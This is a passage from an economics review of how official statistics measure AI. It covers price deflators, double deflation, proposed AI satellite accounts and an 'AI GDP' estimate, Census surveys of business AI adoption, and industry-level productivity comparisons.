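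American official statistics use a separate index for each kind of software. According to Highfill and colleagues, BEA deflates investment in packaged software with a producer price index that it adjusts for quality. For cloud computing, it has added quality-adjusted prices from the research firm 451 Research. BEA has no index for AI alone, and Highfill and colleagues expect it would need private data to build one. Korinek and McKelvey note that even a quality-adjusted price decline of 20–30% a year is unusual in official statistics.

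For software that households buy, BEA uses a component of the consumer price index that has no explicit quality adjustment. *Measurement of "Computer Software and Accessories" Inflation* (Barbarino, Diercks and Miran, 2026) reports that this series fell by about 5% a year for 25 years, then rose at an annual rate of 73% between November 2025 and March 2026. One cause is that the index includes flash drives, whose prices rose by 69% as data centres competed for memory chips. BEA's own category includes software but not flash drives.

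Barbarino and colleagues subtract the contribution of drives and blank discs and get a rise of 52%. However, removing these products should leave only software in the index, and their own figures put the rise in software prices at 74%. On those figures, the flash drives explain almost none of the surge in BEA's category.

Quality improvements could explain more of the rise. The economists compared successive models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found an average improvement of 39% on benchmarks over the four months. If a quarter of that improvement reached consumer software, the 74% rise would become 31%. If half did, it would be about 2%. They have no direct evidence for either proportion. They also point out that a publisher may raise its subscription fee because customers are using AI features more. The customers are then buying more AI, but the index counts the whole increase as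 inflation.

### Double deflation

Better deflators for AI would change measured growth much more for individual industries than for GDP. In double deflation, statisticians calculate an industry's real value added by deflating its output and its intermediate inputs with separate price indexes, then subtracting the inputs from the output.

Suppose an AI provider sells $10 of AI to an insurer each year. The insurer sells households $100 of policies in the first year and $104 in the second, at unchanged prices. The AI is twice as good in the second year, so a quality-adjusted deflator would halve its price.

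| | Year 1 | Year 2, AI price unchanged | Year 2, AI price halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI provider's real value added | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Insurer's real output | 100 | 104 | 104 |
| Insurer's real AI input | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Insurer's real value added | 90 | 94 | 84 |
| Real GDP | 100 | 104 | 104 |

Without the quality adjustment, the AI provider does not grow and the insurer grows by 4.4%. With it, the provider doubles in size and the insurer shrinks by 6.7%, because the insurer appears to use twice as much AI to make only slightly more insurance. GDP grows by 4% either way, since households buy the same policies in both cases.

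If AI makes insurance policies better, for example by helping the insurer settle claims in a day instead of a month, real GDP should be higher. But statisticians would have to adjust the price index for insurance to show the gain, because a deflator for AI would not capture it.

The result changes when AI goes to a final user. If households bought $2 of the provider's $10 of AI directly, halving its price would add $2 to real GDP. The same applies to exports and to AI that businesses buy as investment, such as a three-year licence. For a country that imports its AI, the effect is reversed. If the provider in the example were abroad, the domestic economy would consist of the insurer alone, and the better deflator would turn growth of 4.4% into a fall of 6.7%.

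*Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no official deflator captures the fall in AI prices. It also estimates that almost all sales of model access through the API are intermediate inputs. If so, a better deflator would mainly make AI providers' growth look faster and their customers' growth look slower.

### The bound of 2 and 4 points

Korinek and McKelvey calculate, as an upper bound, that real GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if the quality improvements in AI had passed directly into final output.

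Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure for 2025. Spending on AI compute was about 0.3% of American GDP in 2024, and measured AI output then rose almost 24-fold. The extra output is worth about 7% of GDP at the higher 2024 prices and about 0.7% at 2025 prices. The Fisher formula averages the two and gives just under 4%. Because the two valuations differ by a factor of ten, the estimate is very sensitive to errors in the deflator.

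In the insurance example, the bound also requires the extra 10 of AI to become an extra 10 of insurance that the official figures missed entirely, which double deflation rules out for ordinary intermediate inputs. Some such gains probably exist in industries where quality is hard to measure, such as health care, but nothing suggests that they match the improvement in benchmark scores one for one.

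The case for counting training in GDP is stronger, because training is investment. By the same arithmetic, counting a threefold efficiency gain as extra investment would add roughly half a percentage point to growth in 2025. That would be a large revision, but it assumes that a model trained with a third of the compute is worth as much as before, even though competitors can now also train one with a third of the compute.

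Korinek and McKelvey do not think errors in measuring AI are yet large enough to change headline GDP much. They accept the finding of Syverson and others that mismeasurement did not explain the productivity slowdown after 2004. That finding holds even though official price indexes understated how fast computer chips were getting cheaper.

One argument is that AI could differ from chips and the internet because it may replace labour, whereas they mainly made workers more productive, so their gains were limited by how much people could do. This is a reason to expect AI's share of spending to grow, but AI bought as an intermediate input would still cancel out of GDP however large that spending became. The errors in GDP would grow if households bought more AI directly, for example to draft a will instead of paying a law firm.

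## Satellite accounts and "AI GDP"

Even with better price indexes, the national accounts would still lack a total for AI. BEA's *Early Estimates of AI’s Economic Impact* describes a choice between a paradigm shift in economic statistics and a narrower effort to improve data in particular areas. Satellite accounts, also known as thematic accounts, are the narrower option. They regroup activity that GDP already includes around one theme and leave GDP itself unchanged. BEA compiles them for tourism, outdoor recreation and the marine economy, among others. Korinek and McKelvey propose something closer to a paradigm shift, an "AI GDP" that treats the AI industry as if it were a foreign country.

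### BEA's three steps

BEA builds most of its satellite accounts from the supply and use tables. To do this for AI, Highfill and colleagues would choose the product categories that belong to AI production, isolate the AI share of each, and then use the tables to calculate the value added and jobs in each industry that makes them.

Suppose a country has a GDP of $10 trillion, and its statisticians choose four product categories.

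| | Output ($ billion) | AI share | Value added per $1 of output | AI value added ($ billion) | Jobs (thousand) | AI jobs (thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 80 | 50% | 0.60 | 24 | 200 | 100 |
| Software | 600 | 10% | 0.70 | 42 | 700 | 70 |
| Cloud and data services | 400 | 20% | 0.60 | 48 | 500 | 100 |
| Research | 800 | 10% | 0.60 | 48 | 1,500 | 150 |
| Total | | | | 162 | | 420 |

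AI production comes to 1.6% of GDP. For simplicity, the table assumes that each product comes from a single industry. Real supply tables include, for example, the software that banks write for themselves, so there part of the software row would belong to banking.

The calculation assumes that the AI part of each industry resembles the rest of it. A company that sells access to a model may spend most of its revenue on computing, while a company that sells payroll software spends little on it. If AI software yields only $0.30 of value added per dollar of output, its value added falls from $42 billion to $18 billion and the total falls to $138 billion. The job figures have the same weakness, since an AI company may employ far fewer people per dollar of sales than others in its industry.

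### How the boundary sets the answer

Official definitions of AI differ in ways that would change which products an AI account includes. Highfill and colleagues compare four of them. The Census Bureau's definition covers computer systems and software, with data analytics and text analytics as examples. The US Patent and Trademark Office includes AI hardware. Highfill and colleagues leave open whether data centre construction belongs in an AI account.

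In the example, 10% of software counts as AI because AI is its main purpose. If the statisticians instead counted every program with an AI feature, the share might be 40%, which would add $126 billion of value added. If they also included $100 billion of data-centre construction, with 70% of it for AI and $0.50 of value added per dollar, that would add another $35 billion. AI production would then be $323 billion, or 3.2% of GDP, twice the first estimate for the same economy.

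A satellite account with a broad theme can cover a large share of GDP. BEA put the digital economy at 10.0% of American GDP in 2022, compared with 1.8% for the marine economy. The digital economy account covers software and cloud services, but also much that has little to do with AI, such as telecommunications. An AI account would overlap with it, because BEA allows the same product to appear in several satellite accounts. Adding the AI and digital economy shares would count some software twice.

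The overlap could also make AI appear to grow when only product descriptions have changed. If publishers add an assistant to every office program and BEA counts any program that contains AI, nearly all software moves into the AI account, whether or not customers use the assistant. Counting only the AI part would avoid this, but a bundled assistant has no separate price.

### The data for the AI share

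The AI shares in the example are invented, and BEA would have to estimate real ones from sources outside the tables. For chips, the International Trade Administration publishes trade figures for dozens of categories of semiconductors, and the Census Bureau tracks trade in advanced technology products, but neither source separates AI chips from other chips. The private firm IDC sells data on AI hardware revenue, but buying it may require special funding. Company filings are free, and a few could cover most of the market because it is so concentrated. However, filings do not always separate what a company produces in the United States from what it produces abroad, which is a serious gap for chip designers whose factories are in Asia.

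For software, BEA could estimate AI output from official data on occupations. If 80 of a publisher's 1,000 employees are data scientists, software testers or database architects, statisticians might treat 8% of its output as AI. In 2025 Highfill and colleagues thought such figures might serve as a ceiling, because these employees also do other work. But AI output could exceed that ceiling, because the method leaves out ordinary programmers who build AI products. In a 2026 restatement, Highfill and colleagues suggest using the figures only for trends and comparisons.

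Any share BEA estimates for software will also go out of date quickly. Carollo and colleagues find that companies that make AI models have grown extremely fast and now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's gross output. A share estimated two years ago would miss much of that growth.

Cloud computing has the best precedent because BEA has used IDC's data to estimate cloud services for the digital economy account. But private data are usually less representative than government surveys, which have much higher response rates. Even with an accurate total for cloud services, BEA would need to know AI's share of it, which the large cloud companies do not publish.

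Research is the only area where a government survey has included direct questions about AI. In the National Science Foundation's survey of business research, 2,590 companies reported AI research spending in 2019, but the survey has not consistently included questions about AI since. Federal research spending appears in each agency's budget documents, which are laborious to combine, so statisticians could easily miss some of it. A single programme can be large, such as the $2 billion for AI research that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency announced in 2018.

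Other figures can help check the trend. In a 2019 survey, about 0.5% of private firms said they had sold AI technologies in 2016–2018. The share of American patent applications that involve AI rose from 9% in 2002 to nearly 16% in 2018. Neither figure measures production, because the survey figure counts large and small firms equally and many patents never lead to a product.

### Official work in the United States

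In the June 2026 blog post that promised BEA's experimental statistics, Arora listed data-centre construction, algorithm development and energy use among the activities that contribute to AI production. That scope is wider than that of Highfill and colleagues, who concentrated on chips, software, data services and research. The list suggests that BEA may have decided to include data-centre construction, which would raise the total considerably during a building boom.

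In late November 2026, BEA still planned to publish the statistics before the end of the year, but now described them as measuring the "SI economy". An executive order of 29 September 2026 had told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". In early December, the latest news on BEA's home page still did not include the release.

The speed of the work suggests that BEA is relying on existing data. Highfill and colleagues say that a new satellite account often takes years, because staff have to consult experts, agree on a scope and vet sources. Congress or another agency usually has to fund one. The "experimental" label therefore matters, and a first estimate could change a great deal if BEA later revised the boundary or the AI shares.

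### Britain and other countries

Britain is at an earlier stage. In its September 2026 plan, the ONS identified several product categories relevant to AI and explained why it chose them, but it has not published estimates. The account would follow national accounts principles, as BEA's would. The ONS describes it as one possible way to track AI investment, production and use across the economy.

The ONS says it still has to resolve problems of residency and economic ownership. National accountants credit production to the country where the producer is resident, and an asset to whoever bears the risks and receives the benefits of using it. Coyle and Poquiz also count cross-border inputs among the main gaps in measuring AI.

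Suppose a British insurer pays £100 for an AI service from the Irish subsidiary of an American developer. The model runs on servers in Britain, in a building owned by a British property company. If a British subsidiary owns the servers, it might charge the Irish company £40 for computing and pay the landlord £10 in rent. Ignoring other costs, British value added is £40, and the country exports £40 of computing and imports £100 of AI. If the Irish company owns the servers itself and has no staff or accounts in Britain, statisticians may count the landlord as the only British producer. British value added is then £10, although the computing is done on the same servers in the same building.

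A data centre landlord's spending may not count as AI. The Next Web's *UK digital infrastructure investment hit £11.2bn in 2025* reports that the ONS classifies a property company that owns a data centre under real estate, so its spending is left out of the digital infrastructure figures. Those figures also exclude cooling systems, server racks and data. The ONS says it cannot yet identify investment in data centres or their output, even though the government now designates them as critical national infrastructure.

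The lack of detail affects how economists interpret the latest growth figures. British GDP grew by 0.7% in the third quarter of 2026, and output in computer programming grew by 4.4%. According to EconoTimes' *UK GDP Growth Reaches 0.7% as Computer Programming Output Rises*, the Office for National Statistics could not isolate how much AI and cloud computing had contributed to companies' turnover.

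Britain's science and technology department, DSIT, uses lists of companies instead of industry codes. DSIT's *Digital and Technologies Sector Statistics* explains that frontier technology firms usually make up a small part of many industries, so a selection of codes either includes much irrelevant activity or misses firms. The UK government used such a list to estimate the AI sector's value added at £11.8 billion, about 0.4% of GDP. These lists miss AI that a bank or retailer develops for itself, which a product-based account could include. Officials also update the lists, which can distort measured growth. The count of AI companies rose by 85% in two years, but some of that increase may come from finding firms that already existed.

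Other countries' interest in an AI account predates ChatGPT. In a 2022 global consultation by the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts, which drew replies from 46 economies, about two thirds of respondents rated the visibility of AI in the accounts as of medium or high relevance. The €257 billion of AI investment that Fonteneau and colleagues estimated for the European Union is about 1.5% of GDP. That share is not comparable with the British one, which is less than a third as large, because the British figure counts value added.

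### An island of AI

Korinek and McKelvey ask what the GDP of the AI industry would be if all its data centres and laboratories were on an island with its own national accounts. The island imports electricity, chips and human labour from the rest of the economy and exports the answers its models produce. Its GDP is the value of its final products minus its imports.

Answers that the island sells to people and firms elsewhere count as exports. Training a model counts as investment, because the island keeps the model and uses it later. Chips also count as investment, but the island imports them, so the investment and import entries cancel in the year of purchase. AI that researchers use to develop other AI never leaves the island, so it is not an export.

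| AI GDP, 2025 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Training | +109.6 |
| AI services | +164.4 |
| Data-centre labour | −0.4 |
| Electricity | −11.9 |
| Labour for AI services | −11.0 |
| Total | 250.7 |

The total is about 0.8% of US GDP, similar to the yearly revenue of American passenger airlines. Unlike Furman's estimate that the AI buildout raised GDP by about 0.3%, AI GDP measures the size of the industry without accounting for what its workers, chips and electricity would otherwise have produced.

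None of the five components is a total from company accounts. Korinek and McKelvey start from their estimate of $219.2 billion of computing in 2025 and assign half to training. They multiply the other half, used for inference, by 1.5 to get the value of AI services. This markup is based on Epoch AI's data on companies' profit margins and covers the return on the model and the value added by the software around it. They set the labour for AI services at 10% of the computing used for inference, a provisional figure based loosely on consumer web companies. For data-centre labour, they assume a constant number of staff per unit of rack space.

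These assumptions reduce to a short formula:

AI GDP = 1.2 × spending on compute − electricity − data-centre labour

The 1.2 is 0.5 for training plus 0.75 for services, minus 0.05 for services labour. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results.

| Assumption changed | AI GDP, 2025 ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| None | 251 |
| Markup of 1.2 | 218 |
| Markup of 2 | 306 |
| Services labour at 30% | 229 |
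| Two thirds of compute for inference | 265 |
| Rental prices 25% lower | 185 |

The rental price matters most in this range because it affects both training and services. The multipliers stay the same every year, so AI GDP has to grow at nearly the same rate as estimated compute spending. Its growth of about 145% in each of 2024 and 2025 is therefore not separate evidence of how fast the industry is growing.

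Korinek did this research in his roles at the Peterson Institute for International Economics and the University of Virginia, not in his post at the Anthropic Institute. Readers concerned about his connection with Anthropic can recalculate the total using a different markup or rental price in the formula.

### What the $250 billion contains

Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) treats the $250 billion as market spending on AI computing power, and therefore as clearly part of GDP. However, spending on compute is $219 billion, and much of that is imputed rent on chips used by their owners. Customers also may not have paid $164 billion for AI services, because Korinek and McKelvey apply the 1.5 markup to all inference, including free chatbot answers. They consider this an advantage because revenue figures omit free services, but it means that part of AI GDP may lie outside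 ordinary GDP.

AI GDP also leaves out labour. The St. Louis Fed's *Gross Domestic Product* (2026) notes that GDP includes what both labour and property produce, but on the island labour is an import, so only the output of property remains. The bakery that sells $100 of bread uses $40 of flour, so its value added is $60. An "oven GDP" would also subtract the $45 of wages, leaving only the bakery's $15 surplus.

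For the same reason, BEA's coming figures will not be comparable with the $250 billion. A satellite account would include wages, which would add at least $11 billion to the table's total. It would also include the pay of AI researchers, which Korinek and McKelvey leave out because it would enter their calculation once as investment and once as an import. Putting chips in the account would raise BEA's figure further, because BEA would count American chip designers' value added as AI production, while the island treats their chips as foreign goods.

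### Imported chips

The island's AI GDP depends heavily on who owns its chips. Korinek and McKelvey assume that the island owns them, so it pays for them once and then uses them for years without any further deduction. If the island hired the same chips from owners elsewhere, the hire charge would be an import every year, like the bakery's payment for a hired oven. The full $219.2 billion of computing, including the electricity and data-centre labour that the rental price covers, would then come off the value of the island's products. After services labour is also deducted, AI GDP would be about $44 billion instead of $251 billion.

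Ownership also affects ordinary GDP by industry, but there a change of owner only moves value added from one industry to another. The island has no other industry to receive it, so the choice of owner determines most of the estimate. In practice, OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies, whose data centres Korinek and McKelvey also place on the island.

A related objection is that AI GDP does not deduct the chips' depreciation. Suppose each H100-equivalent, with its share of the building, costs $40,000 and lasts five years. The 10.7 million units that Korinek and McKelvey estimate for 2025 would lose $86 billion of value in a year, leaving AI GDP at $165 billion net of depreciation. If the units lasted three years, net AI GDP would be $108 billion.

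The island's accounts deduct the cost of electricity, which is used up within the year, but never the cost of chips, which last several years. GDP doesn't deduct depreciation either, so this is not an error by the usual standards. It is a larger problem here because Korinek and McKelvey define AI GDP as the value associated with AI computation "rather than human brainpower", and much of a chip's price pays for the work of the engineers and factory staff who made it.

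### Services that firms buy

Most AI services go to firms, which use them up making other products. Counting those services in AI GDP is not in itself double counting, because the buyers' value added excludes what they pay for them. The provider's value added stays in total GDP, so Korinek and McKelvey's statement that intermediate AI "nets out" of GDP is true only of spending on final products.

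Adding AI GDP to ordinary GDP would count some output twice. The design firm's $25 code generator would count once by itself and again in the price of the $100 program. To divide the economy into an AI part and a human part, economists would have to subtract the island's exports from the output of the firms that buy them. For 2025, that would leave roughly $30 trillion for the human part. The subtraction would be imprecise, because AI GDP includes free services that ordinary GDP may not have recorded.

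### $31 trillion

Korinek and McKelvey also calculate AI GDP in real terms, using their steeply falling price index for AI services. From 2023 to 2025, real AI GDP rises by a factor of 744, from $42 billion to $31.2 trillion in 2023 dollars. The 2025 figure is larger than the whole of American GDP that year, which was roughly $29 trillion in 2023 dollars.

The figure is so large because it values 2025 output at 2023 prices, when the same quality of answer cost far more. Nobody would have bought that much AI at those prices. Valuing both years at 2025 prices gives the same growth but a much smaller figure.

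| | AI GDP in 2023 ($ billion) | AI GDP in 2025 ($ billion) | 2025 figure as a share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 2023 prices | 42 | 31,213 | About 107% |
| At 2025 prices | 0.34 | 251 | About 0.8% |

Economists can therefore use the real series to discuss growth but not to compare AI with the rest of the economy. The growth rate depends almost entirely on the price index. If AI prices had fallen by 40% a year, as in Zhu's hedonic index for 2025 and early 2026, AI GDP in 2025 would be about $0.7 trillion in 2023 dollars, not $31 trillion.

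Real AI GDP also grows faster than Korinek and McKelvey's index of AI production, at about 2,600% a year against about 2,300%. They attribute the difference to imports such as electricity and labour, which grow more slowly than output. The markup probably contributes too, because it raises services from 50% to 60% of the island's output, and quality-adjusted services grow much faster than quality-adjusted training.

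Korinek and McKelvey compare the island with a country whose exports become so cheap that it gains little from producing more, a case that the economist Jagdish Bhagwati called "immiserizing growth" in 1958. With the price of an answer falling by 94% a year, the island has to export about 16 times as many answers after a year to buy the same amount of electricity. Bhagwati's country ends up poorer, but the island's income in current dollars rose sixfold in two years, enough to buy about six times as much electricity at unchanged prices.

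### Complement or replacement

Korinek and McKelvey present AI GDP as a complement to GDP. They accept that GDP reflects how fast people's economic welfare improves, and say that their own measures track growth in AI's productive capacity, which may or may not lead to similar gains for people. *Measuring the AI Economy Before GDP Can See It*, a review of their work, also recommends reading the growth figures as a measure of capacity rather than welfare, and proposes satellite accounts that publish a range of results for different assumptions. Ranges would suit AI GDP because plausible changes to a single assumption move it by tens of billions of dollars.

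This reply answers the objection about the $31 trillion better than the one about the chips. A measure of capacity can reasonably grow much faster than the economy. But if AI GDP is meant to show how much of the economy comes from AI rather than people, it needs a defensible way to account for the work of the people who make the chips.

Korinek and McKelvey argue that AI should be measured now because governments will need the figures before the accounts are ready. Most advanced economies rely heavily on wage taxes, which would raise less if AI replaced workers, and official statistics cannot show how much a tax on AI would raise instead. The current-dollar figure is the relevant one for estimating that revenue. A 1% levy on AI GDP would have raised about $2.5 billion in 2025, whereas applying the same rate to the real series would give $312 billion.

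In *Where is AI in GDP statistics* (2026), Korinek and McKelvey urge agencies to start AI satellite accounts immediately, since it took decades from the first proposal to count research as investment. An agency could start one without adopting the island. Korinek and McKelvey suggest that their estimates of physical capacity and compute spending could go straight into a satellite account and help fill the gap in data on cloud services.

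## Surveys of AI use and their link to productivity

A satellite account would show how much AI a country produces, but not whether AI makes its users more productive. To study that, economists need to know which firms and industries use AI, and statistical agencies mostly find this out by surveying firms.

### The two American surveys

The Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey has a long questionnaire and a large sample, so it can cover a technology in detail, but its results are slow to appear. The 2023 edition asked about AI use in 2020–2022, and the results came out in autumn 2024, according to Goldschlag's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, a review for the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank. Some editions have not asked about AI at all.

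The Business Trends and Outlook Survey is a short survey that the Census Bureau runs every two weeks. The bureau divides 1.2 million employers into panels of about 200,000 and surveys one panel each round, so each firm receives the questionnaire every 12 weeks. Firms report whether they used AI in the last two weeks and whether they expect to use it in the next six months, answering yes, no or do not know. Only 10–15% reply, which still gives 20,000 to 30,000 responses a round. However, Goldschlag finds that about 28% of the state-level figures are missing because the bureau withholds results that could reveal confidential information.

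In the U.S. Census Bureau's survey round covering 21 September to 4 October 2026, 24.6% of firms said they used AI, up from 17.3% in early November 2025, according to a chart by the consultancy Kent Applied (*Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*). Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, gives a similar rate of about a quarter in December, and more than 60% among computing and publishing firms. Large firms use AI much more than small ones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six rounds to early October and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with between 21% and 24% in every size group below 50 employees.

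Larger firms are more likely to use AI, so the share of workers whose employer uses AI is higher than the share of firms that do. Suppose a country has 90 firms with 10 employees each and 10 firms with 200 each. If 14 of the small firms and 4 of the large ones use AI, 18% of firms use it. Those 18 firms employ 940 of the country's 2,900 workers, so the employment-weighted rate is 32%. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found the same two rates for the United States between November 2025 and January 2026. If the ratio between them has not changed, firms using AI employed about 44% of American workers by October.

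The ONS estimated that about 35% of British firms with ten or more employees use AI. Leaving out smaller firms explains little of the gap with America, because most American firms with ten or more employees have fewer than 50, and their rate is no higher than the national average. The rest could come from differences in survey questions, timing or actual use. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, avoided part of this problem by surveying nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms use AI.

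### When the question changes

Until November 2025 the Business Trends and Outlook Survey asked whether a firm had used AI "in producing goods or services". It then began asking whether the firm had used AI in "any of its business functions". A bakery whose bookkeeper drafted emails with a chatbot should have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Goldschlag reports that the share of firms using AI rose from 10% to 17% as a result.

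Multiplying all the old figures by 1.7 to get one continuous series would assume that the change affected every kind of firm equally, and Willison's charts suggest it did not. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the rate rose from about 12% in September 2025 to about 30% in February 2026, a factor of 2.5. Some of that rise is real growth, but large firms also have more departments, such as marketing and personnel, that the old question left out.

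The old series was misleading even before the question was broadened. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the Census data that appeared to show AI use by the largest firms falling from about 14% to 12%. A year later, on the broader question, the rate for those firms was about 40% and still rising.

The Census Bureau changed the wording again on 19 October 2026, after the executive order that renamed AI. The question now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and notes that the term was formerly AI. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that the share of firms unsure whether they use AI then rose to 13.9%, though nobody has established that the new name was the cause. The bureau had also replaced the examples in the question, dropping "machine learning" and adding marketing, product design and pricing. Sending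 the old wording to half of a panel would have shown how much the new question changed the answers, and a third version with only the name changed would have separated the effect of the name from that of the examples.

Firms' expectations are a useful check on these breaks. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and an April note from the Federal Reserve (2026) found that this matched the actual rate at the end of June. In the new series, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 20–23% of firms expected to use AI within six months, when the current rate was 17–20%. The rate had passed the top of that range by autumn.

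### Why workers report more use than firms

Late in 2024, 27% of American workers said they had used generative AI at work in the previous week, according to a survey by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming that Goldschlag summarises. The Census Bureau's estimate of the share of firms using AI was still below 10%.

Part of the gap comes from counting people instead of firms, since large employers are more likely to use AI. Another survey, by Hartley and colleagues, found that 36% of workers used AI by December 2025, close to the employment-weighted 32% in the Census data. But the 32% includes everyone who works for a firm that uses AI, whether or not they use it themselves. If half of them do, they make up 16% of all workers. To reach 36%, another 20% of all workers must use AI at firms that did not report using it, which would be almost three in ten of those firms' employees.

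The Census Bureau's survey could easily miss some AI use. An employee may use a chatbot without telling anyone, and the person who fills in the form may be a junior employee who knows little about other departments. Executives may have a better view, which could be one reason Yotzov and colleagues found much higher rates than the Census Bureau, though Goldschlag notes that researchers disagree about this. Another reason is that the executives' survey also counted related technologies such as robotics and autonomous vehicles. On that definition, 78% of American firms used AI, but only 54% used language models to generate text.

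Worker surveys also disagree with one another. Gallup put use at work at 19% in 2025, and Pew Research put it at 21%. A Census release from August 2026, carried by Newsroom America, put it at 55%. Household surveys ask a broader question. According to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026), 57% of American adults said in June 2025 that someone in their household had used AI at least once in the previous two months. That figure can include a parent who doesn't use AI but whose teenager uses a chatbot for homework.

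### What a yes or no leaves out

Many firms cannot answer the question at all. Highfill and Samuels compiled the replies to four Census surveys.

| Period covered | Used AI | Did not use AI | Did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2018 | 3.4% | 89.9% | 6.7% |
| 2021 | 4.8% | 95.2% | Not offered |
| 2020–2022 | 5.2% | 70.2% | 24.6% |
| 2023 | 4.4% | 81.2% | 14.4% |

The true rate of AI use in the 2020–2022 survey was between 5.2%, if none of the firms that did not know whether they used AI did so, and 29.8%, if all of them did. The fall to 4.4% in 2023 is also suspect, because that figure comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which covered two weeks instead of three years.

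Highfill and Samuels suggest removing the "don't know" option, as the survey covering 2021 did. This would simplify the table, but firms would be just as unsure of the answer. Only 4.8% answered yes for 2021, so nearly all the firms that would have chosen "don't know" must have answered no.

AI embedded in ordinary software makes adoption rates even less informative. A firm that learns its accounting package contains AI can truthfully report using AI, although its work hasn't changed. When most office software contains AI, nearly every firm with a computer will count as a user, and the adoption rate will no longer distinguish a law firm that has handed its research to AI from one that has a better spelling checker.

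Firms that report using AI vary widely in how much they use it. Bonney and colleagues find that 57% of adopters use AI in three or fewer business functions. More than two thirds of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues use AI regularly, but they average only 1.5 hours a week.

### Comparing industries before and after 2021

Highfill and Samuels used these surveys to study whether AI affected productivity. They ranked 19 broad sectors by the share of firms that reported using AI in 2020–2022, including firms that had only tested it. They called the top quarter AI-intensive. It consists of information, real estate and rental, professional and technical services, management of companies, and education.

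They then turned to BEA's production account, which divides each industry's output growth into four parts:

output growth = contribution of capital + contribution of labour + contribution of intermediate inputs + total factor productivity growth

An input's contribution is its share of the industry's costs multiplied by its growth. If wages are 30% of costs and the amount of labour grows by 2%, labour contributes 0.6 percentage points.

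The account covers 61 private industries, 11 of them in the AI-intensive sectors. The next table gives average growth in percentage points a year. The last column is the change in the AI-intensive industries minus the change in the others.

| | AI-intensive, 1998–2021 | AI-intensive, 2022–23 | Others, 1998–2021 | Others, 2022–23 | Difference in change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 4.03 | 5.29 | 1.00 | 2.97 | −0.72 |
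| Capital | 1.29 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.30 | −0.46 |
| Labour | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.94 | −0.76 |
| Intermediate inputs | 1.26 | 1.63 | 0.13 | 2.14 | −1.65 |
| Productivity | 0.75 | 2.01 | 0.47 | −0.41 | +2.15 |

Highfill and Samuels estimated the last column with a regression that controls for each industry's average growth and for conditions common to all industries in a given year. They found that productivity growth in AI-intensive industries was 2.1 points a year higher than it would have been had it changed as it did in other industries. AI-intensive industries also relied less on additional labour and intermediate inputs, and purchased services accounted for most of the effect on intermediate inputs. The estimates for productivity, labour and intermediate inputs are statistically significant, but those for output and capital are not.

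The table also shows that productivity growth rose by 1.26 points in the AI-intensive industries and fell by 0.88 points in the others, so about two fifths of the 2.1-point estimate comes from industries that used little AI doing worse. The labour saving comes entirely from these other industries. Labour's contribution rose there from 0.07 to 0.94 and hardly changed in the AI-intensive industries.

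In 2022 and 2023, hotels, restaurants and airlines were still rehiring after the pandemic, while software companies and consultancies had kept working from home throughout. The method assumes that shocks like the pandemic affect both groups equally. If they didn't, the estimated effect of AI includes part of the recovery.

The size of the estimate is also hard to believe. In the AI-intensive sectors, 7% of firms or a little more used AI in 2020–2022. If these were large firms that produced a fifth of their industries' output, they would have had to become about 10% more productive every year for two years, beyond any improvement at other firms, to raise the whole industry's productivity growth by 2.1 percentage points. ChatGPT was not available for the first 11 months of those two years.

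Highfill and Samuels tried a second definition of intensity, based on AI use in 2018. It replaces education with finance and insurance in the top group and keeps the other four sectors. This change lowers the productivity estimate from 2.1 points to 0.9, with a standard error of 1.0. That result is compatible with both no effect and an effect of 2.1 points.

The result's fragility is not surprising, since the 11 AI-intensive industries provide only 22 observations over two years. They come from five sectors, so one sector's good year can move the average. The regression also weights all industries equally, regardless of size.

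Industry data also mix users and producers of AI. The information sector includes software publishers and data-processing companies, so rising sales of AI could look like a benefit of using it. Research on computers in the early 2000s separated the two groups. Highfill and Samuels say separating them is even harder for AI, since its main producers often sell many other things. They assume that the effect of using AI outweighs the effect of producing it.

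The labour results deserve the same caution. In AI-intensive industries, employment of workers under 25 grew relative to that of workers aged 25 to 44, while their relative hourly pay fell. But Goldschlag cites a study of payroll records by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22–25 in occupations exposed to AI. Both could be right, because the payroll study compares occupations and the BEA paper compares industries. Highfill and Samuels call their findings preliminary and do not treat them as proof that AI raised demand for young workers.

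### Costs and prices

In April 2026 Highfill and Samuels applied the same comparison to prices. AI-intensive industries raised their prices by 2.3% a year in 2022 and 2023, up from 1.2% before, while other industries raised theirs by 5.6%, up from 2.2%. The acceleration was therefore 2.3 percentage points smaller in AI-intensive industries. Labour's share of output in these industries also fell by 1.1 percentage points a year relative to the others, while the shares going to capital and materials rose.

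This finding is less independent of the earlier one than it looks. In the production account, an industry's price growth equals the contributions of its input prices minus its productivity growth. In the main specification, labour and materials costs held prices down by 1.3 points relative to other industries, but higher returns to capital and more expensive services offset nearly all of that. The remaining difference in price growth is the 2.1-point productivity gap from the February paper, with the sign reversed.

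The price result still holds under the 2018 definition, with a gap of 2.4 points, but input prices now account for about 1.5 points of it and productivity for only 0.9. The labour saving is larger under this definition, which is consistent with AI reducing demand for workers, but also with a shortage of workers in restaurants and hotels that pushed up wages there. Highfill and Samuels also suggest that firms might be temporarily underpaying workers to cover the cost of adopting AI.

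### Evidence from finer data and from managers

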